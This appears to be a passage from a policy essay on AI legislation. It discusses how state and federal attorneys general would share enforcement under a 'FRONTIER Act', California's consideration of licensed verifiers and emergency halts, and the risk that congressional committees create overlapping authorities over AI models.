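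The FRONTIER Act has a more independent second line of enforcement, because state attorneys general can ask to receive the reports and can sue developers. The federal attorney general can put a state's case on hold by suing for the same violations, but the state can continue if a court dismisses the federal case without settling the matter. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a state's case but might not be able to end it.

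States could do more if the final law lets them keep stricter rules. A California report of November 16 considers licensed verifiers and emergency halts. If California adopted both, a developer might need to satisfy a state verifier as well as a federal one. California should choose its own verifiers and tests to keep the benefit of a second verifier.

Congress could also create overlapping authorities without intending to. Saxena reports that a 269-page draft on AI would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special AI panel because they wanted to protect their own areas. If each committee gives a role to the department it oversees, several officials may examine the same model without anyone having decided what each should look for.
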